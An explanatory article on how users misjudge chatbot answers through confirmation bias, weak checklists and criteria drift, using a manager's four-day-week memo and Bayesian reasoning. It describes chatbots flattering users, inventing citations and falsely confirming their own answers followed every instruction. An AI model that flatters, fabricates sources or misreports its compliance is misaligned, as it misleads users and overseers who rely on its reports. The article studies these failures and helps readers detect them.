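# Self-assessment and confirmation bias when users evaluate chatbot outputs

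## What it means for a user to grade a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text is likely to continue. Users mostly judge a chatbot's answers on their own. They compare each answer with what they asked for, sometimes using a written or mental checklist, and some then ask the chatbot whether it followed the instructions. The person judging usually wrote the request, has an opinion on the subject and hopes for a particular result. Psychologists have long studied how people weigh evidence in that position. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have studied the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear.

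Suppose a manager wants her company to move to a four-day week. She asks a chatbot for a memo on her plan and tells it to avoid flattery, cite at least five studies, name the plan's weaknesses, use a clear structure and give a confidence level for each claim. The memo has headings, short paragraphs and a section headed "Weaknesses". It contains five citations with authors, journals and years, and it labels each claim "high" or "moderate". It has no compliments, and she gives it five out of five.

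Three of the five studies do not exist. The weaknesses listed are that some staff will need a few weeks to get used to the timetable and that shared calendars will have to change. The answer omits the question most likely to make the plan fail, which is who will respond to customers on the fifth day.

### From criteria to verdict

A user grades a chatbot's memo in six steps. She writes the criteria, asks for the memo, reads it, scores it, asks the chatbot to confirm the score, and draws her conclusion.

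None of the manager's five instructions mentions correctness, presumably because she took it for granted, as many people would. When researchers interviewed astronomers about a chatbot for *From Queries to Criteria* (2025), all of the astronomers put the overall correctness of the answers first. When the manager then asks her question, her wording shows that the plan is hers and that she likes it.

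Reading an answer and scoring it are hard to separate in practice, and people do both less carefully than they think. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), some of the evaluators' explanations did not fit the scores they gave chatbot answers, and the evaluators tended to accept sources after a superficial look. None of them noticed that one answer planned a journey with spare time for reaching the terminal at Aveiro, in Portugal, but none for reaching the meeting after arrival. A single mark also leaves out much of the reasoning behind it. The researchers who worked with the astronomers found that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had too little detail to show which criteria people had applied, and relied mainly on the interviews.

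The manager next asks whether the memo meets all five instructions, and the chatbot replies that it does. This reply is a self-check, a chatbot's own report on whether its answer is correct or follows the instructions. Here it comes from the same system that invented the three studies. The manager concludes that the memo is sound and sends it to her board. Her only information from outside the conversation was what she already believed.

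### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In the standard review, *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) stresses that people usually do this unwittingly. They think they are weighing the evidence, whereas a barrister who builds a one-sided case knows what she is doing. The bias also appears in laboratory tasks where people have no reason to care which hypothesis is true. The manager can therefore fall into it without being vain or careless.

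The bias first affects the search for evidence. People testing a hypothesis tend to ask questions whose answer will be yes if the hypothesis is true, which is part of what psychologists call the positive test strategy. The manager asks whether the memo has citations and lists weaknesses, but not which of the citations she would be unable to find in a library.

Confirmation bias also affects how people interpret what they see. Nickerson describes an experiment in which John Darley and Paget Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a school test. Those who believed the child came from a well-off home rated her performance above her grade level, and those who believed she came from a poor one rated it below. Similarly, a manager who expects a frank memo can read "staff will need time to adjust" as frankness, while a reader who expected a sales pitch would notice how mild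 the admission is.

The third form is biased memory. Deanna Kuhn gave children and young adults evidence that conflicted with theories they favoured, and later asked them to recall both. They tended to remember the two as more consistent than they had been, sometimes by misremembering the evidence and sometimes the theory. A week after reading the memo, the manager may recall that the research supported her plan but forget which claims were marked only "moderate".

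The first two forms stem from an error in judging evidence. An observation D supports a hypothesis H only to the extent that D is more likely when H is true than when H is false, that is, to the extent that the ratio P(D | H) / P(D | not H) exceeds 1. People often consider only the numerator. Suppose H is "this study exists" and D is "the citation has an author, a journal and a year". Real studies nearly always come with these details, so the citation looks like good evidence, but a chatbot that invents a study will usually supply them too. If, for illustration, the details appeared in 98 of 100 real citations and 95 of 100 invented ones, the ratio would be about 1.03, and the citation should barely raise the user's confidence that the study exists.

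Most of the experiments in Nickerson's review concern people dealing with cards, numbers or other people, and none involves a chatbot. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, argues that the conversation itself adds a feedback loop. Asking why a theory is definitely true invites an answer that assumes it is, and later answers build on earlier ones. The argument is conceptual, and Du presents no data. Du also applies the term "confirmation bias" to the chatbot, which blurs the useful distinction between the person's bias and the chatbot's contribution, which has a separate name.

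### Sycophancy, fabrication and the false positive

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its measurements. It first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested, then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It counts agreement as sycophancy only where the claim called for correction or qualification. The paper treats leaving out a relevant concern as one way a response can endorse too much. By that standard the manager's memo is sycophantic, although it contains no flattery, because it leaves out the objection about customers. Her instruction to name the plan's weaknesses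 applied to that objection, but she checked only that the memo had a section on weaknesses.

The evidence on today's chatbots is mixed and changing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants and found that they gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and that they often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 newer models. These models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers, but the tendency to match praise to the user's preference had grown stronger. That tendency is the relevant one for someone asking about her own plan.

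Fabrication is content that a chatbot invents and presents as fact. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. They called a reference fabricated if its title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated by this definition; among the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. When the title and an identifier did lead to a real paper, the author list was correct only about half the time, typically because the model had kept the first author and made up the rest.

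These rates would mislead a reader who uses one of the newest chatbots. In 2023, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that fabricated citations had become rare, though some models still produce them. Topaz and colleagues included small and old models in their tests, and they asked for one complete reference for a particular gap, which is harder to provide than a general reading list. Three invented studies out of five is therefore a bad result for late 2026, and more likely from a small model than a leading one, but it is plausible. In an earlier audit of published papers, Topaz and colleagues found a surgery article with 18 fabricated references out of 30, and Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, reported on fabrications in a consultancy's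 own publication about AI.

Somebody accepted those texts before they went out. A false positive is a wrong or fabricated answer that the evaluator accepts as good, as the manager did when she gave the memo five out of five. Having accepted it, she had no reason to look again. If she had rejected a sound memo instead, she would have lost some time, but she might well have discovered the mistake when she tried to write a better one.

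Repeating the evaluation may not help the manager either. Reliability is how far a judgement stays the same when someone repeats it or another person makes it, and validity is how far it measures what the evaluator wanted to measure. If the manager rereads the memo next month and gives it full marks again, and a colleague with the same checklist does too, the verdict is reliable. But it isn't a valid verdict on whether the memo is sound, because both of them only checked that it had citations. Users' evaluations of language models reflect expectations more than performance, according to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), and an expectation can stay the same from one reading to the next. Vibe-testing, in which people try a model on their own prompts and judge it by their impression of the answers, raises the same doubt about validity.

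### Why approval shapes the chatbot

A user's verdict can also affect later versions of the chatbot, because developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the chatbot so that the preference model scores its answers highly. Whatever raters like becomes more frequent, whether or not they had good grounds for liking it. Ratings from ordinary users can enter the same process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, for which the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. The users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, and the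 company released it based on their reaction, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI published that account on 2 May, a week after the release, and conceded that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The strength of this effect is disputed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. When a user's request reflects a false belief, light training increases agreement with that belief if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. For a single request, the size of the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that agreed before training, so the shift is small if the model almost never endorsed the falsehood before training.

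Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a collection of ratings made by Anthropic, an AI company. They found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though people also favoured truthful answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at the same collection and two others. In each, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less validating answer from the share in which people preferred the more validating one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where the user's claim was valid and deserved agreement. However, on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points. The evidence is too mixed to say that people generally reward flattery, but even a weak and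 uneven preference for validation is enough to teach chatbots to flatter.

### Three questions in one score

The manager's five out of five could mean that the memo is true, that it followed her instructions, or that it suits her. She is not equally qualified to judge all three, and a single score doesn't show which one she judged.

She has the final word on whether the memo suits her, because no expert can tell her that she is mistaken to like short paragraphs and a dry tone. She knows this better than anyone else does, but it is a poor guide to the other two questions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that the version of a chatbot that held best to correct answers under pressure got the lowest marks for respect and satisfaction from people who discussed topics such as the four-day week with it.

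She can say what her instructions mean, because she wrote them, but whether the memo followed them also depends on facts she may not know. She can tell by reading whether the memo has what she meant by "clear structure," and she can settle most of "no flattery" the same way. But an instruction to cite five studies means five studies that exist, and the memo cites only two that do. An instruction to name the plan's weaknesses means the ones that matter. To know whether the memo named them, she would need to know what they are, which is partly why she asked.

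Being the user gives her no authority on whether an answer is true. That authority comes from experience and evidence, and a colleague with the same experience would have just as much of it. A manager who had run a four-day week at another company would probably have noticed at once that the memo left out the fifth-day customers, and an astronomer can catch a chatbot's mistake about stars. For the three missing studies, a library catalogue search would count for more than even her careful opinion of the memo.

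## How a checklist can pass a fabricated answer

A checklist is the set of criteria, written or mental, that a user expects an answer to meet. The manager's memo met all five of hers, although it contained three invented studies. This could have happened even if she applied the list carefully. A memo with invented sources can avoid compliments, cite five studies, include a section on weaknesses, use headings and label its claims about as easily as a sound memo can, so passing all five items was weak evidence that the memo was sound. The strength of the evidence from each item depends on the percentage of sound memos that pass it and the percentage of memos with invented sources that do.

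### What a pass is worth

As with the details of a citation, passing an item is evidence only if sound answers pass it more often than fabricated ones. Call a memo fabricated if it contains invented sources and sound if it does not. Suppose also that the items are independent: among sound memos, passing one item makes passing another no more likely, and the same holds among fabricated memos. Then, after a full pass,

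posterior odds = prior odds × ∏ P(pass item i | sound) / P(pass item i | fabricated)

The prior odds are the odds that the memo is sound before the user checks it, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. ∏ means multiplying the ratios for all the items together.

Suppose, for illustration, that the manager is initially 80% confident that the memo is sound, or odds of 4 to 1, and that 95% of sound memos and 90% of fabricated ones pass any given item. Each pass multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and all five multiply them by about 1.31. Her odds rise to 5.2 to 1, and her confidence to about 84%. Out of 100 such memos, 80 are sound and 20 fabricated. About 62 of the sound ones and 12 of the fabricated ones pass all five items, so roughly one in six memos with a perfect score contains invented sources.

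Suppose a single item that requires her to open each source replaces all five. Perhaps 95% of sound memos pass, since a dead link or a misspelt title will sink a few, and 5% of fabricated ones slip through. The ratio is 19, the odds become 76 to 1, and her belief that the memo is sound rises to about 99%. She would need 55 of the weaker items to raise it as much. Sound memos pass this item no more often than they passed the others, so the whole gain comes from the fabricated memos that fail it.

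Failing a weak item is more informative than passing it. Under the same assumptions, 5% of sound memos and 10% of fabricated ones fail any given item, so one failure halves the odds that a memo is sound. A checklist about form can therefore be a reasonable way to reject bad memos, even though passing it is a poor reason to accept one.

Assuming that the items are independent overstates how much evidence the checklist provides. A model that writes tidy headings will usually write tidy citations and confidence labels too, because the same fluency produces all of them. The ratio for the second item should compare how often sound and fabricated memos pass it once they have passed the first. If nearly all of them do, that ratio is close to 1. If every memo passes either all five items or none, all five provide only as much evidence as one, and the manager's belief moves from 80% to 81%.

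Measurements of real checklists give similar ratios. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. In one test a model extracted information from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient calls, and in another it wrote descriptions of 100 products. Two of the researchers marked every output as good or bad. For the medical outputs they chose three criteria: the word count, the presence of six required fields and the absence of personal information. The checks flagged a third of the bad outputs and a tenth of the good ones. For the product descriptions they compared four checks on criteria chosen by a person with nine from SPADE, an earlier program that works without human input. The table converts their figures into the ratio used above.

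| Checks | Good answers that pass | Bad answers that pass | Ratio | Chance that an answer is good, before and after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five items about form (illustration) | 77% | 59% | 1.3 | 80% to 84% |
| Opening every source (illustration) | 95% | 5% | 19 | 80% to 99% |
| Medical outputs, three checks | 90% | 67% | 1.3 | 68% to 74% |
| Product descriptions, nine checks from SPADE | 61% | 51% | 1.2 | 51% to 55% |
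| Product descriptions, four checks on criteria a person chose | 61% | 27% | 2.3 | 51% to 70% |

The bad outputs in these tests had faults such as leaked personal details or leftover complaints from reviews, not invented studies. Programs applied the checks, so some misses may reflect a flawed program rather than a badly chosen criterion. Still, the medical checks were about as useful as the manager's five imaginary items, and on the product descriptions four checks did better than nine.

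### How often there is something to catch

The starting odds of 4 to 1 were an assumption, and they are too generous for some questions. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put ten questions from each of five health topics to five chatbots, and two experts rated the 250 answers. The audit appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), the experts found 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, adds that no chatbot gave a fully accurate reference list and that the references scored 40% for completeness. A real reference with missing details also scores badly, so this score does not mean that 60% of the references were invented.

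The chatbots wrote confidently throughout and declined only two of the 250 questions, so a confident tone did not indicate a good answer. They did worst on open-ended questions, the kind the manager asked. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were to open-ended questions, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. However, the researchers chose subjects on which misinformation is common, and the chatbots they tested are now nearly two years old.

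Newer models do better on average, but they differ a great deal. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers about an injury to the cartilage of the wrist, 11 from each of four chatbots. Four answers from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, while those from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. Eleven answers without an error are weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable, because one that went wrong on a fifth of such questions would still answer all 11 correctly about 9% of the time.

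The prior odds also depend on how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know. Two models might each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly. If one guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest and declines the others, it gives 18 wrong answers for every 70 right ones, so the odds that an answer is right are roughly 4 to 1, the same odds the manager started with. If the other guesses wrongly on only 5% of the rest and declines the others, its odds are about 47 to 1. These rates are invented, and results on short factual questions may not carry over to memos, but the choice of chatbot could matter more than a perfect score on a checklist of weak items.

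### Criteria that the chatbot can see

The manager's checklist items are weak partly because she included them in her request. A checklist in the prompt acts as writing instructions, and the model produces the sort of text that usually follows such instructions. Asked to "cite at least five studies," it produces text with five citations, whether or not five relevant studies exist.

Suppose, again for illustration, that she had not mentioned weaknesses, and that 60% of sound memos but only 20% of fabricated ones would have raised a serious one anyway. Finding one would have tripled the odds that the memo was sound. Once she asks for weaknesses, nearly every memo has a section on them, so the ratio between the two rates falls from 3 towards 1. Her request for a confidence level has the same problem. The chatbot will reliably label its claims "high" or "moderate", but nothing in the request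 ties those labels to how often the claims are true.

Even without being asked, chatbots also produce answers that have the features a checklist looks for but lack the substance. In *Plausibility as Failure*, researchers asked about an AI & Democracy Summit in Brussels in April 2025, which never took place. Gemini described the summit, listed its outcomes and cited credible documents on subjects that such a summit might have covered, but not on the summit itself. A user who opened them would have found real pages from respectable sources, so the answer would have passed even the strong item from the worked example.

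A reader can check whether a citation is present, whether its source exists, and whether the source supports the claim. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) similarly recommends separate checks for a citation's presence and its support. All five of the manager's citations are present, but only two of the sources exist, and she has not checked whether those two support the claims.

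Adding instructions can make an answer worse. Commey tried five versions of a prompt on two small models, with 30 test cases for each of three tasks. Firmer formatting instructions helped both models extract data in the required format. But when Commey added a set of generic rules to the user's prompt, only 9 of 30 answers from one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, passed checks on their citations and content, down from 26. Both models were small enough to run locally and are now old, so the size of that drop is weak evidence about a leading chatbot. Still, the result suggests that users who keep adding rules should check that the chatbot still follows the earlier ones.

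It is still reasonable for the manager to state criteria. Requiring five citations gives her five studies to look up, and she may need a short document with headings. But it is a mistake to treat the memo's meeting those criteria as evidence that it is true. The formula implies that she will learn more about whether the chatbot can find the serious objections to her plan if she leaves one of them, such as the question about customers, out of the request and checks whether it appears in the memo.

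Some users ask a chatbot to write the checklist as well. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compares criteria from ten experts, ten lay users and five language models. The experts were dietitians and mathematics teachers, and the lay users had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required the cereal to have less than 20% of the recommended daily limit of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and for protein. One model required the explanation to include a detailed assessment of the added sugars. Almost any paragraph about sugar would satisfy the model's criterion, even if the answer recommended a cereal that failed the dietitian's.

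The models' criteria generally stayed close to the wording of the prompt. In the nutrition tasks, the lay users wrote no criteria about the safety of a diet, either before or after they saw the chatbots' answers, while the experts wrote several. The lay users cared about plain language, layout and cost. These are sensible criteria, but an answer that recommends a dangerous diet can meet all of them.

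### How readers merge the items

The reader can also make the items overlap. If she bases all five scores on one general impression of a memo, they reflect a single judgement, and multiplying their ratios is a mistake.

*Plausibility as Failure* (December 2025) examines how this happens. Six researchers in communication technology took part. One managed the materials, three evaluated chatbot answers, and two evaluated the same answers before analysing what the three evaluators had done. The evaluators did not know which chatbot had written an answer or see each other's scores. The answers came from versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat available in 2025.

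The first round had ten questions about real events, such as the Olympic Games, and the evaluators scored each criterion on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". The second round had seven everyday problems, and its form listed questions without naming the criteria. It also covered clarity and satisfaction. In the third round, the evaluators had six answers per chatbot to prompts that the team had written to mislead, about charters, events and other things that do not exist. They used a simpler form, with a yes-or-no question about whether there was an error and space for a description.

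In the first round the evaluators mixed up many of the criteria. They wrote about depth, bias or consistency under correctness, and about agreement or depth under relevance. The analysts found fewer such confusions after the names were removed, but some evaluators still treated usefulness, for instance, as general credibility. The analysts concluded that the evaluators had reduced the detailed list to a few overall impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer was.

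Length and references influenced those impressions. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer as "too brief". When the team asked about the rights of bus passengers whose journey is delayed, Gemini's answer was 1,551 words long and Le Chat's was 386, but the longer one was not correspondingly better. Evaluators tended to find answers with more references more credible, whether or not the references were relevant, and they seldom complained about material unrelated to the question.

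The yes-or-no form did not stop this. One of the misleading prompts asked what had changed in a UNESCO Charter on AI Education that does not exist. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, drawn from other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction, although they belonged to the research team and knew what the study was about. An evaluator checking for "recognises that the charter does not exist" would have found the correct statement and could have stopped reading there.

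The study has serious limits. It had only three evaluators and two analysts, all from one university, which is too few to estimate any rate. The prompts and forms both changed between rounds, so nobody can tell whether the simpler form helped. A copying error removed the citations from the first round's assessment. The team also reported that the workload was overwhelming, which may have pushed them towards quick impressions. A user with one memo has less to read but is also less likely to have been warned that it may contain traps.

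In Shankar and colleagues' study, nine participants used EvalGen to give each output a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Three said it was hard to keep every criterion in mind at once. Those three and one other wanted to grade each criterion separately. Separate grades would not make the criteria any better at catching fabrication, but they would at least show which criteria the reader had considered.

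### Criteria drift

Reading outputs can also change the criteria on a user's checklist while she is applying it. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners, who had all built products or company systems with language models, use EvalGen. For each of 100 tweets, a model had to name up to three well-known people or things, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria and grade outputs while thinking aloud.

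Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs mixed proper nouns with other words, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs dropped the hash sign from "#Nike" but kept the name, and was no longer sure what the rule about hashtags meant. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

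Users' criteria may drift because they are learning what they want. Few users can list in advance everything that might be wrong with an answer, and seeing a bad one brings a requirement to mind. Shankar and colleagues compare this to instructors revising a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria permanently, since a new model or prompt produces new behaviour to react to.

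Szymanski and colleagues found clear cases of such learning. Their participants wrote criteria after reading a prompt, then read three answers from 2024 models and revised or added to their lists. One dietitian saw an answer that recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, which she considered potentially harmful, and added a rule against both. She already knew the danger but had not thought to write it down. The new rule made her list stricter, and the answer that prompted it would fail the revised list.

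Drift can also mean that people fit the standard to the answer. In the same study, experts, lay users and models all began writing criteria for features that the answers already had. After reading an answer that opened by calling a product a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added a criterion requiring an early verdict of that kind. In the nutrition tasks, the experts wrote no criteria about whether the output was understandable before they saw any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. New or revised criteria that called for follow-up questions to the user averaged 0.6, compared with 2.6 in the first phase. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift at all or closer to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches its training data too closely to be useful on anything else.

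If the manager adopts a criterion because the memo in front of her meets it, the memo was bound to pass, whether sound or not. The ratio in the formula is then exactly 1 for that item, so ticking it should not change her belief about whether the memo is sound. Loosening an old criterion until the memo fits has much the same effect. A criterion she adds because the memo got something wrong is different, since the memo fails it and the next one may too.

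A list drawn from the answers also cannot include what all of them leave out. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) built Attune, a system that compares records such as student essays or leases in pairs and derives scoring criteria from the differences. They note that it can find only qualities that the records show. The eight experts who tried it accepted its criteria quickly and rarely went back to them after a first inspection. Some added a criterion of their own, saw that no record met it, and took this as a sign that the system's list was complete. With chatbot answers, that inference could be a serious mistake. If the manager asked for ten memos and none of them discussed who would answer customers on the fifth day, she would most need the criterion that every memo failed.

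Starting from the material has some merit, though, because a standard that no real essay can meet is also a bad standard. A participant who was grading student essays with Attune remarked that it is easy to be too harsh on the first few with no marking scheme, or with one supplied in advance.

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had 15 practitioners refine criteria for a language model that acted as the judge, over six tasks and 131 evaluations. Some participants made their criteria more specific to the task, while others changed their own verdicts or switched to a different model as judge. Any of these changes can bring a person and an automatic judge into agreement, but only examining the reasons would show whether that agreement was justified.

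Both readings of drift fit what people did in these studies, often the same people within the same hour. None of the studies measured whether the later criteria caught more errors than the earlier ones, so we don't know how much of the drift is improvement. That probably depends on what the criterion is for. Reading the memo can teach the manager what she likes, but not whether a cited study exists, so relaxing her standard of truth as she reads only makes it easier to meet.

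### When a checklist improves grading

Written criteria can make grading much more accurate. In their tests of Attune, Chopra and colleagues had a language model score three sets of records that experts had already scored, once with a short prompt and once with the written scoring guidelines that came with the records. The guidelines raised exact agreement with the experts from 36% to 78% on 86 simulated casualties, rated for severity on a four-point scale, and from 12% to 41% on 500 student essays, scored from 1 to 6. They hardly helped on 500 products rated for relevance to a search on a three-point scale, where agreement rose from 54% to 56%.

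Some of that gain may not come from the guidelines, because an automatic method also tuned some of the prompts. When the model had one scored example for each point on the scale instead of the guidelines, tuning brought the match to 46% for the casualties and 31% for the essays. The guidelines improved the match far more than the examples did, at least for the casualties.

The casualty records differ from the manager's memo in three ways that probably explain much of the success. Professionals had worked out the guidelines in advance, so the guidelines did not shift to fit the records, whereas the manager wrote her own list. The records contained the relevant facts, such as whether a patient was breathing or had a pulse, while the facts needed to check the memo were in a library catalogue. Finally, the manager gave her list to the chatbot that wrote the memo, whereas the patient descriptions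 did not come from a system that had seen the guidelines and was producing text to satisfy them.

A checklist written by experts can still miss false answers if it measures something other than accuracy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, used established instruments for rating health information to score answers about primary aldosteronism, a hormonal disorder. One of these, DISCERN, was a poor fit because it is a questionnaire for information about treatments, and most of the patients' questions were about other things. The chatbots' scores differed, but Chen and colleagues warn that this does not establish that any chatbot was more accurate than the others.

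## How questions that look for a yes produce false confidence

The manager checked her memo by asking questions that would get a yes if the memo was good, and each one did. The best-known experiment on this habit is more than sixty years old and uses only three numbers.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The correct rule was that the numbers had to increase.

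Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard each time that her numbers followed the rule, and concluded that each number had to be two more than the last. Wason's rule required only that the numbers increase. All four sets fit both rules, so the yes answers gave her no reason to prefer hers. Trying 2-4-7 would have distinguished the two rules, because it fits Wason's but not hers.

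On average, the students who got the rule right the first time had tried eight sets, and the others fewer than four. Wason also divided the number of sets that clashed with a student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the students who were right the first time and 0.24 for those who began with a wrong rule.

Students did not always drop a rule after hearing that it was wrong. In just over half of these cases, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted the rejected rule. Three students immediately restated the same rule in different words. One of them had said that the numbers must ascend in regular steps. When told that this was wrong, he proposed that the third number exceeds the second by as much as the second exceeds the first. A user who rephrases a question to a chatbot may likewise believe that she has asked a new one.

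Eventually, 21 of the 29 students found the rule, but they had an experimenter to tell them when they were wrong. The manager has no one to do that, and Wason pointed out that the same is true in real life in general.

### When looking for a yes makes sense

Psychologists often cited this experiment as evidence of confirmation bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what was called confirmation bias was a positive test strategy, in which people test cases where they expect a yes. People who do this are not necessarily protecting a belief, because the answer can still be no.

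A positive test, which tries a set that fits the guess, can get a no only if the guess allows sets that the real rule excludes. Suppose someone guesses that the numbers go up by two. If the real rule were "three even numbers", the set 1-3-5 would fit the guess and get a no. If the real rule were "consecutive even numbers in ascending order", the guess would be too broad, and only sets that fitted it could expose the mistake. Wason picked a rule that was broader than almost any guess 2-4-6 suggests. When a guess is narrower than the rule, every positive test gets a yes.

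People usually don't know which of these situations they are in, so Klayman and Ha worked out which kind of test is more likely to prove a guess wrong. Let t be the share of all cases that have some property, and suppose the guess picks out about the same share. Then

P(guess is wrong about a case it picks out) / P(guess is wrong about a case it leaves out) ≈ (1 − t) / t

If the property is rare, the ratio is large, and positive tests are the better way to find mistakes. For example, a chatbot might invent 10 of 100 citations. A user suspects 10 of the 100, perhaps because she has never heard of the journals, and is right about five. If she looks up a citation she suspects, she has a 50% chance of finding that her suspicion was wrong. Five of the 90 she trusts are invented, so looking up one of those has only about a 6% chance of exposing a mistake. The first chance is nine times the second,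 as the formula predicts.

The manager's questions about her memo are less useful because sound memos are a small subset of tidy ones, just as number sets that go up by two are a small subset of those that go up. Her questions about the plan can have the same fault. Suppose she believes that a four-day week keeps productivity up, and asks for examples of companies that switched and stayed productive. If nearly every company in her industry stayed productive in those years, whatever its hours, she will get plenty of examples. To find out that the shorter week made no difference, she would have to ask about companies that kept the fifth day.

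### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

Wason's students chose their own tests and got honest answers, whereas a chatbot user often says what she thinks and lets the chatbot choose the examples. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (February 2026), Batista and Griffiths worked out how this affects a person who has no confirmation bias and updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

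She starts with some data, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability, p(h | d₀). She tells the chatbot one of these explanations, h\*, and it replies with a new example, d₁. She then multiplies her belief in each explanation by the probability of that example if the explanation were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An impartial chatbot ignores h\* and draws its examples from the world as it is. With enough of them she will reach the truth, as long as it is among the explanations she considers. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect if her explanation were right. She doesn't know this and updates in the same way as before. Batista and Griffiths showed that, on average, she then gets nowhere:

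Σ p(h | d₀, d₁) × p(d₁ | h\*) × p(h\* | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The sum runs over every explanation she might have named and every example she might have received. Her average belief in any explanation is the same after the conversation as before it, because the chatbot produces each example exactly as often as she expected to see it, so the increases and decreases in her belief cancel out. The proof assumes that people name explanations in proportion to how likely they think each one is.

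Individual beliefs still change, even though the average belief does not. Someone who keeps naming the same explanation keeps receiving examples that fit it and becomes steadily more certain of it. If 100 people are undecided between two explanations and half of them name each, 50 may end up almost certain of one and 50 of the other. The average belief in each is still 50%, but half the people are now almost certain of something false.

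Two examples can be enough to produce false confidence. Suppose the rule is either "numbers that go up by two" or "numbers that go up", and the user thinks them equally likely. Suppose also that every valid set goes up by two under the first rule, but only one in ten does under the second. She names the first rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24. If she treats them as random valid sets, each one multiplies the odds in favor of the first rule by 1/0.1, or 10. After two examples the odds are 100 to 1, and she is 99% sure.

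But the chatbot chose both sets to fit her guess, and it could have done that whichever rule was true. She was equally likely to see them either way, so if she knows how they were chosen, she should stay at 50%. Similarly, if the manager asks for three companies that succeeded with the four-day week and gets them, her confidence shouldn't change, because a chatbot could name three real ones whether nine in ten trials had succeeded or only one in ten.

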